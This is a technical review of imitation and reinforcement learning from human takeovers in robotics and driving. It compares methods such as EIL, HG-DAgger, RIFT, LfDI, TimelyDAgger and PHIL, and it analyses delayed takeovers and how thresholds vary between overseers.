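In these figures, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as many total steps as EIL and fewer human ones, although Spencer and colleagues report that the real-car test confirmed EIL's advantage in the amount of data needed. HG-DAgger's final policy also kept further from obstacles, but EIL's steering was 38 per cent less jerky. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the expert had left alone. This is plausible, and it suggests that autonomous steps are useful mainly for teaching ordinary driving. The evidence comes from one car on one corner, with an expert told to step in as consistently as possible.

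A third experiment used a less consistent overseer. Spencer and colleagues trained a network to play a car-racing game and used its scores to decide when to take over, but it often scored similar-looking states very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The paper attributes the plateau to bad states that the overseer treated as good and good states that it treated as bad. But HG-DAgger doesn't use autonomous steps, so wrong labels on those steps can't be the whole explanation.

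### How much an autonomous step tells

Bayes' rule shows what EIL's assumption leaves out. Suppose that 10 per cent of the agent's steps are bad, and that the overseer takes over on 40 per cent of the bad steps and 1 per cent of the good ones. The probability that an autonomous step is bad is then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{no takeover}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 0.063.$$

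In 1,000 steps, 100 are bad and the overseer lets 60 of them pass, so a learner that counts every autonomous step as good mislabels most of the bad ones. A takeover is much more informative than its absence. Of the 49 takeovers, 40 are on bad steps, so a takeover raises the probability that a step is bad from 10 to 82 per cent, while the absence of one lowers it only to 6.3 per cent. If the overseer catches 90 per cent of bad steps, the probability that an autonomous step is bad falls to 1.1 per cent. EIL's assumption that autonomous steps are good is therefore reasonable when the overseer is vigilant, but poor when the overseer misses more than half of the errors.

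Many autonomous steps in a row would be strong evidence against a fault if each step gave the overseer an independent chance to catch it. Suppose a fault, such as a robot's bad grip on an object, is either present for a whole autonomous stretch or absent from it, and that its initial probability is 10 per cent. If the overseer had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching it at each step, ten steps without a takeover would reduce that probability to 0.07 per cent.

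But successive chances to catch a fault are rarely independent. Suppose instead that the overseer has a one-half probability of watching the whole stretch and otherwise looks away throughout. While watching, they take over on 80 per cent of bad steps and 2 per cent of good ones, which gives the same average takeover rates as before. After ten steps without a takeover, the probability of a fault is 5.8 per cent. After 100 steps it is 8.9 per cent, higher than it was after one. An overseer who was watching would probably have taken over at least once in 100 steps, if only by mistake, so the absence of takeovers mostly indicates that nobody was watching.

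The same problem arises if the overseer is attentive but doesn't recognise a certain fault, or doesn't mind it. They will let it pass the hundredth time for the same reason as the first, so a log with a million autonomous steps may contain only a few independent judgements.

### Why an overseer may do nothing

Approval is one explanation for the absence of a takeover, but there are at least four others.

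An overseer who does not take over may not be paying attention. Participants in the study by Hoque and colleagues got less done when they had to watch three robots themselves than when the software asked for help, probably in part because they missed failures, although deciding which robot to help also takes time. Spencer and colleagues concede that supervision with EIL still requires alertness, and in 2020 they planned a user study to test their claims. The 2021 version tests an inconsistent program instead of users, so it does not show how a person's attention changes over an hour of watching a car that seldom fails.

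The overseer may let a mistake pass because they expect the agent to recover. Someone who has seen a robot miss a grasp and succeed on the next attempt has a good reason to wait. The correction may also not be worth the effort, which MILE represents by its constant $c$. Finally, the error may not be visible yet. A cup held too near its rim looks secure until the arm tilts it, so a label based on what the overseer did at the time will mark the bad grasp as good.

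These reasons for not taking over affect different steps. An overseer who looks away at random misses small and large errors alike. One who wants to avoid the effort of taking over mainly lets small errors pass, one who trusts the agent lets pass the errors it usually repairs, and one who cannot see well misses the early causes of later failures. Any attempt to correct the labels should account for these differences.

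### Positive and unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers call data of this kind positive and unlabelled, because some of the positive cases are labelled and none of the negative ones are. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. In a takeover log, the positive cases are the bad steps. Takeovers label some of them, and the autonomous steps are unlabelled.

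Most methods assume that every positive case has the same chance $c$ of receiving a label, whatever its features. This assumption has the name "selected completely at random". Here it means that the overseer catches the same share of bad steps in every state, so that

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = c \, P(\text{bad} \mid s).$$

If $c$ is 0.4 and the overseer takes over on 8 per cent of visits to a state, the agent's action there is bad on 20 per cent of visits. (The formula assumes that overseers never take over on good steps. With the earlier 1 per cent of false alarms, the answer is 18 per cent.)

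Bekker and Davis call the assumption that all unlabelled cases are negative the simplest and most naive. EIL makes this assumption for every autonomous step except the last 15 before a takeover. But under the formula above, treating unlabelled cases as negative lowers all the estimated probabilities by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. This may help explain why EIL still works, since its agent only has to pick the action with the lowest score.

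A learner that needs the actual probabilities has to know $c$, which can't be estimated from the log alone. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that missing labels can result from few positive cases or from a low rate of labelling. For example, if the overseer takes over on 4 per cent of steps, the agent could be making mistakes on 10 per cent of steps and the overseer catching 40 per cent of them, or the agent could be making mistakes on 5 per cent and the overseer catching 80 per cent. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) mentions the remedy of labelling a small random sample of the data. A reviewer could judge 500 random steps from the recordings. If 50 are bad, the rate of bad steps is about 10 per cent and $c$ is about 0.4. The reviewer can also see what happened after each step, and so recognise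 errors that weren't visible to the overseer.

More seriously, $c$ is unlikely to be constant. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) considers positive cases that belong to several subclasses. The assumption of a constant $c$ fails if the labelled and unlabelled cases contain these subclasses in different proportions. Suppose that half of a robot's bad steps are sudden swerves and half are stalls, and that the overseer takes over on 70 per cent of the swerves and 10 per cent of the stalls. The average is still 40 per cent, but swerves make up seven-eighths of the labelled cases and only a quarter of the unlabelled ones.

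Dividing by 0.4 now gives absurd estimates of the probability of a bad step, 175 per cent in a state where the robot always swerves and 25 per cent in one where it always stalls. The estimates also rank states in the wrong order. The overseer takes over on 10 per cent of visits to a state where the robot always stalls and 14 per cent of visits to one where it swerves one time in five, so the first state looks better.

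Bekker and Davis discuss two weaker assumptions. The first lets the chance of a label depend on the features of the case, which permits an unbiased correction if that dependence is known. The second is that the chance rises the more clearly positive the case is. Cases can then be ranked by how likely they are to be positive, even if the exact relation is unknown. This second assumption suits an overseer who responds more readily to more obvious mistakes, but not the stalling robot, whose behaviour is obviously bad yet seldom interrupted.

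*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a statistical test of whether $c$ is constant. The test first identifies likely positive cases among the unlabelled ones, then checks whether the labelled cases have the same distribution of features as the positive cases overall. With takeover data, the first step may fail when the test is most needed. If overseers never interrupt stalls, for example, the log has no labelled stalls to help identify the unlabelled ones.

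### The policies that nobody interrupts

A learner could also stop judging individual steps and, as RLIF does, look for a policy under which the overseer does not take over. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa) shows that there can be very many such policies and that some are useless.

In an invented task with a single state, an agent can land, hover or crash, for rewards of 1, 0 and −1 respectively. Its policy sets the probability of each action. If the overseer interrupts only crashes, every policy that never crashes avoids takeovers completely, yet the average rewards of these policies range from 0 for always hovering to 1 for always landing.

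For tasks with many states, Pronovost and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The achievable values of $d^\pi$ form a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape like the triangle but usually with many more dimensions. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the overseer takes over after action $a$ in state $s$. The expected rate of takeovers is

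$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

This expression is linear in $d$, so its minimum lies on a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger side. If the overseer interrupts every action except the best one, the face is a single corner and avoiding takeovers solves the task. If they interrupt only one bad action in one state, the face contains almost every policy that avoids it. The paper measures how informative the gate is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. In the triangle, this difference is 1.

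The paper's main illustration is a simulated lunar lander whose overseer stops the run if the craft descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

### Choosing among them with a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one cloned from demonstrations, and maximises

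$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right].$$

The first term penalises takeovers, and the second penalises departures from the prior policy. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and a small number $\omega$ sets the strength of the second penalty.

Suppose the prior in the triangle lands with probability 0.6, hovers with 0.2 and crashes with 0.2. As $\omega$ shrinks towards zero, RIFT removes the crashes and preserves the ratio of landing to hovering, so the agent lands 75 per cent of the time. Under the corresponding analysis, RLIF yields the most random policy on the edge, which lands half the time. But if the prior had landed with probability 0.2 and hovered with 0.6, RIFT would land only 25 per cent of the time. The paper proves that no rule for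 choosing a policy from a face with more than one member is best for every possible reward, so RIFT depends on a prior that already favours the behaviour the task requires.

The paper also proves that RIFT improves on its prior in the rate of takeovers, but a policy can have fewer takeovers than its predecessor and still be worse at the task.

In the experiments, the overseer was a policy trained on the task's true reward. It could only stop a run and gave no corrective actions. By default, it stopped a run when the value gap exceeded a threshold. RIFT outperformed RLIF on the lander, a running robot and a two-legged walker. RIFT's advantage was largest when the threshold was high, so that takeovers carried little information, and when the prior was good. The RLIF in these comparisons is RIFT with $\omega$ set to 0.

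Pronovost and colleagues then made the lander's overseer less reliable. The table gives a selection of the success rates.

| Change to the simulated overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Stops the run 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops the run 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of warranted stops | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of warranted stops | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 80% of successful runs by mistake | 47% | 92% |
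| Stops 99% of successful runs by mistake | 59% | 61% |

Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way, so small differences between rows mean little. Mistaken stops harm RIFT most because they end the run, so the agent rarely gets experience near the ground. Missed stops do less damage. If the overseer misses 99 per cent of warranted stops, the average penalty for a bad action shrinks to a hundredth of its former size but still applies to the right actions.

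This robustness to missed takeovers probably doesn't extend to inattentive people. In the experiment, the overseer had an independent chance to react at each step, so even with 99 per cent of stops missed, a fault that lasted 70 steps had about a 50 per cent chance of ending the run. A person who looks away for a minute misses every faulty step in that minute. Training also ran for 2.5 million steps, which would take a person almost 70 hours to watch at ten steps a second.

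Other tests used overseers who cared about only one aspect of the flight. When the overseer's rule concerned horizontal motion, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes, which the rule did nothing to prevent. When a rule about vertical speed forbade even the expert's normal descent, RIFT learned to approach more slowly and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Neither the expert nor the prior had flown this way, so staying near a prior doesn't prevent the agent from finding new solutions.

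The researchers also constructed a case where RIFT should fail. They trained a prior from scratch to avoid takeovers, so it contained no other information about the task. This prior succeeded in nearly half of its runs, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

If the software records a stopped run as the natural end of the task, the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. This loss was enough to make the lander avoid takeovers and forget how to land, even with the explicit penalty set to zero. RIFT therefore records the stop as an interruption and adds the estimated value of the next state.

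Pronovost and colleagues used simulations rather than human subjects because it is hard to control precisely when a person intervenes. Their results show that avoiding takeovers can be a poor goal and that a good prior can compensate, but they do not show how large the effect is for a typical human overseer.

### Drivers who stop correcting

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with people in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They describe EIL's good states as those in which the operator accepts the agent's behaviour. Their software applies this to a driving assistant that controls only the car's speed. It changes the planned speed around each place where the driver intervened and keeps the planned speed the same on the rest of the route.

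Around each pedal press, the software moves the planned speed halfway towards the speed the driver chose, after correcting for late reactions. If the planned speed was 70 km/h and the driver wanted 80, the plan for the next drive is about 75. If the driver presses the pedal again to reach 80, the following plan is 77.5. Once the driver stops intervening, the software keeps the planned speed it has reached.

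Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5 km route in a moving simulator, first with the ordinary assistant and then with the adaptive one. With each assistant, they could intervene on the first two drives but were instructed not to on the third.

| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
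| Share of driving time with an intervention active | 54.68% | 22.97% |

Thirty-four participants were more satisfied with the adaptive assistant and six were less satisfied. Interventions became rarer as satisfaction rose, which is consistent with drivers leaving the car alone because they approve. An earlier study by the same group also found that drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied.

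Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone used the ordinary assistant first to produce training data for the adaptive one. The way interventions were counted also favours the adaptive assistant. In the ordinary car, a driver who always wanted to go 5 km/h faster counted as intervening for as long as that setting was active. The adaptive car stored the setting, and only new changes counted.

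The study doesn't directly test whether drivers approved of the assistant's driving on the stretches where they left it alone, since the questionnaires asked about each assistant as a whole. There are reasons to doubt that they did. Schwager and colleagues' earlier work found that drivers intervened consistently in some curves but not in similar ones, so leaving the car alone in one curve is weak evidence about the next. Slowing the car also took more effort than speeding it up, because the assistant resumed by itself after the driver pressed the accelerator but had to be switched on again after braking. Drivers may therefore have tolerated a speed slightly too high more often than one slightly too low.

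## Late takeovers and which earlier actions caused them

The action that made a takeover necessary may have happened many steps earlier. Suppose a robot arm working at ten steps a second grips a cup badly at step 40 and then carries it without further mistakes. The cup starts to slip at step 60, and the overseer takes over at step 65. A learner that penalises the 15 steps before the takeover, steps 50 to 64, misses the bad grip. If it penalises the previous 30 steps, it includes the grip but also 29 steps on which the arm did nothing wrong, and so learns to avoid carrying cups.

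### Why takeovers come late

Reaction time is the simplest cause of late takeovers. *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2019) shows a simulated car that leaves its lane several frames before the overseer steers it back. In the paper's model, a takeover at step $t$ depends on the risk the overseer saw at step $t-k^*$, where $k^*$ is an unknown delay. If $k^*$ is fairly stable, a learner can attribute each takeover to the action taken $k^*$ steps earlier.

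This doesn't work for errors that become visible only as they accumulate. A car that drifts one centimetre per step may not worry anyone until it is 30 centimetres off its line. All 30 steps contributed equally, so moving the blame back by $k^*$ picks out a step that is no worse than its neighbours. (The progress model of Teegavarapu and colleagues describes an overseer who reacts to accumulated change.)

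Overseers also wait on purpose. While collecting data, Zhu and colleagues noticed that the overseer sometimes saw the agent slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. Suppose an agent fumbles a grasp in 100 runs and recovers in 90. Only the other ten fumbles can lead to a takeover, so a learner that treats uninterrupted steps as good gets nine favourable examples of fumbling for every unfavourable one. Some of the steps just before those ten takeovers were also sensible attempts to recover.

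### Moving the blame back by a fixed rule

Most methods that deal with delay apply one rule to every takeover. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), from the previous section, penalises a fixed window of actions. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) found that their operator took about two seconds to react, and gave zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover. A harmless action inside this window is therefore dropped from training rather than penalised, as it would be in EIL. But a fault before the window stays in the training set as an example to copy. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that each experiment used a single operator, whose skill and tolerance of risk may have shaped the results.

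Schwager and colleagues stretch each pedal correction backwards along the road. If the correction runs from distance $d_0$ to $d_n$, a point at distance $d$ moves to

$$d' = d - 0.5\,(d_n - d).$$

A driver who presses the pedal from 100 to 140 metres is therefore treated as having wanted the speed change to start at 80 metres. The rule moves the start back by at most three seconds of driving. It assumes that long corrections began later than they should have, but a driver might also keep pressing the pedal because they want a different speed over a long stretch.

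Bi and colleagues interpolate the overseer's corrections back over the steps before the takeover. They also train the agent in two parts, one that predicts a sub-goal several steps ahead and one that chooses actions to reach it. Delay harms the sub-goals less because, even if the overseer's first corrective action comes too late, the car's position a few steps later is still roughly where it should be.

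All these rules change a log's labels but not its contents. They also treat prompt and very late takeovers the same way. Zhu and colleagues tested EIL on delayed takeovers with windows of 5 and 30 steps, and both performed badly. Penalising all 30 steps also failed, probably because the window contained both good and bad actions.

Reinforcement learning can in principle pass the penalty for a takeover back to the earlier action that caused it through its value estimates, but this isn't always enough. In the delay test from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, RLIF failed almost every landing when the overseer was 32 steps late.

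### Ranking segments by the overseer's threshold

Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the method of Zhu and colleagues, assumes that the overseer has a private cost $c^*(s,a)$ for every action and adds it up over a window of recent steps. The overseer takes over when the total for the current segment $\sigma$ exceeds the threshold $\alpha$:

$$C(\sigma) = \sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha.$$

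A distracted or patient overseer has a high $\alpha$, so more cost builds up before they take over. A single error whose cost exceeds $\alpha$ still triggers a takeover immediately.

Suppose segment $\sigma_i$ triggered a takeover when the threshold was $\alpha_i$, and segment $\sigma_j$ triggered none when it was $\alpha_j$. If $\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j$, then $\sigma_i$ must have cost more:

$$C(\sigma_i) > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge C(\sigma_j).$$

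A takeover at threshold 2 therefore ranks higher in cost than any uninterrupted segment at threshold 1 or 2. It can't be compared with an uninterrupted segment at threshold 3, whose cost might be 2.5. EIL would label that segment good only because nobody interrupted it.

LfDI then trains a network $c(s,a)$ to reproduce these rankings. Writing $\hat C$ for the network's total over a segment, the probability that it assigns to a ranking is

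$$P(\sigma_i \text{ costs more}) = \frac{e^{\hat C(\sigma_i)}}{e^{\hat C(\sigma_i)} + e^{\hat C(\sigma_j)}}, \qquad L_{\text{pref}} = -\ln P.$$

If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the network reverses the totals, the loss is 2.13.

The ranking doesn't identify the faulty step, but comparing many segments can isolate it. In the cup example, suppose one 30-step segment contains the bad grip and ends in a takeover, and another contains a good grip and no takeover. If the other 29 steps are the same in both, their costs cancel and the bad grip must account for the difference. But those steps will differ slightly if the agent can see how the cup sits in the gripper. The network could then assign the high cost to the carrying steps instead, since a badly held cup appears mainly in the segments ranked as costly.

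A second loss limits this freedom. In states where the overseer was in control, LfDI adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the overseer's action $a^*$ and trains the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise:

$$L_{\text{expert}} = \bigl(c(s, a^* + \epsilon) - \|\epsilon\|\bigr)^2.$$

The full loss for the cost network and the loss for the policy are

$$L_{\text{cost}} = L_{\text{expert}} + \beta L_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{cost}}, \qquad L_{\text{policy}} = \|a^* - a\|^2 + c(s,a)^2 + R_{\text{policy}}.$$

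Here $a$ is the action that the policy chooses in state $s$, $\beta$ sets the weight of the rankings, and the two $R$ terms penalise large network weights. The policy minimises its predicted cost in every state and copies the overseer's actions where they exist. Like the fixed windows, LfDI operates on the labels. It also assumes that the fault lies within the last $w$ steps, so it still fails when the delay is longer.

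### Driving and humanoid results

Zhu and colleagues had people oversee three simulated driving tasks: a four-lane highway, a roundabout and an unprotected left turn at an intersection. A run ends early if the car leaves the road, drives on the wrong side or hits another vehicle. The preference method in the table learns its costs from people's comparisons of pairs of segments, and it received at least as many comparisons as there were takeovers.

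| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: terminated | Intersection: completed | Intersection: terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Human preferences | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

LfDI's advantage is very large on the highway, but it also used extra runs that nobody supervised and recorded every crash in them as a takeover at the highest threshold. Without those runs it still covered 833 units and terminated 50 per cent of the time, so the extra data account for only part of the gain. At the intersection, its advantage in terminations is about one standard deviation, and it completed no more turns than the other methods. Zhu and colleagues note that other cars often crash and block the road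 there, which limits every method.

The highway experiment had the most takeovers, over 2,200. This probably helped LfDI more than the preference method, because LfDI can use one answer from the overseer about a takeover to rank that segment against many uninterrupted ones, while each human comparison in the preference method covers one pair. But the rankings alone were not enough, since without $L_{\text{expert}}$ the car covered 381 units and terminated in 99 per cent of runs.

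An experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives the clearest measure of the harm from delay, because they trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of corrective data at three levels of delay. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. The task used a simulated humanoid that was too hard for people to control, so a trained policy acted as overseer. Its cost function was the squared difference between the agent's action and the overseer's.

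On the high-delay data, with 150 takeovers, LfDI scored 3,863, the preference method came close with 3,739, and EIL scored 2,433. LfDI recovered about 520 of the 820 points that HG-DAgger lost to delay, though this fraction is rough because the standard deviations are around 300. Having an overseer act earlier still seems better than using a method that compensates for lateness.

### Can overseers report their own threshold?

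The ranking depends on knowing $\alpha$, which nobody can read from an ordinary log. Zhu and colleagues assume that people are generally aware, in hindsight, of how late they were. After each takeover, they asked the human overseer to choose one of four levels:

1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It made a significant mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, or it slowed badly or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
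3. It was in a critical state and would fail without immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

These levels describe how bad the situation had become, which is easier for the overseer to judge than a delay in seconds. LfDI uses only the order of the answers. But to assign level 2 or 3, the overseer still has to guess what would have happened without the takeover.

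If overseers report too low a threshold for takeovers, or too high a threshold for uninterrupted segments, LfDI only loses some comparisons, and the rest are still correct. The opposite errors create false rankings. Suppose an overseer glances at a phone while the agent builds up a cost of 3, the agent recovers, and the log gives that segment a threshold of 1. Every takeover at threshold 1 or above will rank as costlier than that segment, including one whose cost was 1.2. Uninterrupted segments are more prone to this error because nothing in them would prompt anyone to ask the overseer about them.

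In an ablation, Zhu and colleagues replaced the overseer's answers with the target threshold for the run. They had set this target in advance and raised it during training to represent growing trust in the agent. Overseers treated it as guidance but didn't always follow it. With the target as the label, the distance on the highway fell from 928 to 706 and the termination rate rose from 34 to 58 per cent. LfDI still outperformed HG-DAgger, so even a crude label was useful, but the overseer's answers were clearly better.

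The ablation doesn't show how accurate the answers were, because it compares them with a plan rather than the overseer's real threshold. The overseers also knew the target, which may have influenced their answers. Having them rate recordings of the same takeovers twice, weeks apart, would at least show whether their answers are consistent.

### How early should a takeover be?

The other approach is to change when takeovers happen. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of takeover timing on a simulated drawer-opening task in which the object to grasp was in an unfamiliar position. They had a simulated expert take over at one of six fixed times and finish the task, then trained a policy for each time on the same number of expert actions. The policy trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the policy trained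 on takeovers at step 80.

Takeovers can therefore come too early as well as too late. An expert who takes over at the start spends much of the budget on opening the drawer, which the policy can already do. One who takes over after the mistake demonstrates a recovery but may not show the action the policy needed to learn.

TimelyDAgger is robot-gated and works with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It measures how far the model's internal features are from those in successful demonstrations, and requests an expert when this distance exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. After each takeover, it compares the expert's first few actions with the agent's:

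- If the expert first reverses the robot's last movement, the request was probably late, and $y = 1$.
- If there is no reversal and the agent would have done much the same as the expert, the request was probably early, and $y = -1$.
- Otherwise $y = 0$.

The software then sets $\gamma$ to $\gamma e^{-\beta y}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a late request lowers $\gamma$ by about 10 per cent, so the next request comes sooner. This changes the data the robot collects, and the policy then learns from the expert's actions by ordinary cloning.

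TimelyDAgger produced the most successful policy in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model, with an average success rate of 70 per cent. The human-gated comparison, in which a simulated overseer waited for a predefined failure before taking over, averaged 47 per cent. In 12 of the 15 combinations, it did worse than training on the same number of actions from complete demonstrations. On one block-stacking task, 24 per cent of this overseer's actions addressed the part of the task that the policy couldn't do, compared with 88 per cent for TimelyDAgger.

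These results are good evidence that very late takeovers waste expert effort, but a real overseer would often step in before the failure. Zhao and colleagues also tested a real cable-insertion task, where TimelyDAgger did best in two unfamiliar positions. They report selected sequences of 30 trials for each method, so this result is weaker evidence. The reversal cue may also depend on what operators have learned to do. Under *RaC*'s rules, operators always return the robot to a familiar state first, and TimelyDAgger could wrongly count this as a sign of a late takeover and keep lowering its threshold.

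### Showing the overseer what comes next

A person can take over earlier if they can see what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the workspace. Their method, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), shows the next 1.5 seconds of motion and updates it every half second.

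PHIL changes both the data and the labels. Its preview leads operators to take over earlier. While the operator is in control, the agent keeps proposing plans, and PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the actions the robot carried out from the same state. Training then makes the executed actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. Because the agent's mistake and the correction start from the same moment, PHIL doesn't have to search backwards for the cause of the takeover.

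Jiang and colleagues collected five correction runs per condition on real manipulation tasks. Averaged over tasks and amounts of initial training data, PHIL succeeded in 70.3 per cent of trials with one type of policy, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger with ordinary takeovers. With a second type, the rates were 76.9 and 57.8 per cent. An ablation with few initial demonstrations and 25 trials for each figure separates the effect of timing from that of the labels.

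| Task | Cloning, ordinary takeovers | Cloning, early takeovers | Preferences, ordinary takeovers | Preferences, early takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Cook a carrot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 31% | 54% |

Early takeovers alone raised the average by 3 points and preference labels alone lowered it by 6, while combining them gave a large gain. But cloning on a mixture of two early and three ordinary runs averaged 52 per cent, which these trials can't distinguish from PHIL's 54. This suggests that a policy benefits from examples of both avoiding errors and recovering from them. Preference training on the same mixture averaged only 12 per cent, and the experiments don't show why.

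Timing had a clearer effect on what the policies learned to do. Across 120 successful runs each, policies cloned from ordinary takeovers made 214 recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, and those cloned from early takeovers made 21. A policy trained on late takeovers may finish the task and still make recovery movements it doesn't need.

An early takeover also has a drawback, because the agent never enters the dangerous states and the log contains no labels for them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses forecasts to supply these labels. Its method, PPL, assumes that the agent repeats its current action for ten steps, or one second, and shows the overseer where this would lead. If the overseer takes over, PPL copies the correction to the first $L$ forecast states and records the human's action as preferable to the agent's in each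 of them. The preview therefore affects the data, and the copied corrections add labels for states that nobody visited.

The human's action came from the present state, so it may be wrong in a later one. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that expresses the trade-off:

$$J(\text{human}) - J(\text{agent}) = O\bigl(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\bigr).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $\epsilon$ is the training error. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the labelled states differ from those the agent visits, and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how wrong the copied labels are. A larger $L$ should reduce $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ but increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. The bound doesn't give the best value of $L$, but $L = 4$ worked best in the driving experiments.

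With human overseers in a driving simulator, PPL reached a 76 per cent success rate after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them human. The best competing method reached 46 per cent with 4,900 human steps. In an ablation with a simulated overseer, PPL succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for plain cloning, which used the same takeover rule without the extra labels. When the agent had to imitate the copied correction in the forecast states, success fell to 36 per cent. The copied action is often not the right one in those states, but it is usually better than continuing with the mistake, and PPL's labels mark it only as better than the mistake.

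Cai and colleagues ran every experiment in simulation. The preview can only help with faults that appear within the time it covers. In the cup example, the slip begins two seconds after the bad grip, which is further ahead than either PPL or PHIL forecasts.

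## Differences in threshold between overseers and within one overseer

In the lane example, overseer A steps in at offset 2 and takes over once every 22 steps, while B waits until offset 3 and takes over from the same agent once every 33. If B oversees a worse agent, which drifts outward with probability 0.14 instead of 0.1, B takes over about once every 24 steps, so the worse agent looks better than the original did under A. Takeover rates can rank two agents only if overseers with the same threshold watched both.

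### Pooling two overseers' logs

Different thresholds also affect what an agent learns. Suppose a learner penalises the step just before each takeover, as RLIF does. In one cycle, the agent spends an average of ten autonomous steps at offset 1 and drifts to offset 2 on the last of them. The learner penalises that step under A, but under B it penalises the later step on which the agent drifts from offset 2 to offset 3.

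| Data | Autonomous steps at offset 1 | Penalised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle under A | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| One cycle under B | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| One cycle of each | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000 steps of each | 758 | 45 | 6% |
| Three cycles under A, one under B | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

The pooled rates, none of which describes either overseer, depend on how much data each person supplied. A change in the work rota therefore changes the penalty even if the agent and both overseers stay the same.

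Differences in threshold do little harm when the task is to stay in lane, because drifting is bad whoever is watching. They matter more when overseers disagree about whether something is a fault. Suppose overtaking saves time worth 0.7 and each takeover carries a penalty of 1. Overseer A always takes over when the agent tries to overtake, and overseer B never does. An agent trained under A alone should not overtake, and one trained under B alone should. On pooled data, the average penalty equals the share of overtaking attempts that A supervised, so the agent will learn to overtake if that share is 60 per cent but not if it is 80 per cent.

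### How much people differ

The most direct evidence comes from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), in which 27 people watched recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could intervene once per scenario by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so differences in timing within a scenario came from the participants.

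The 11 robotics novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solves a problem in that time. The differences were statistically significant, but the analysis probably overstates the certainty because it seems to treat all 108 takeovers as independent, although each person made four.

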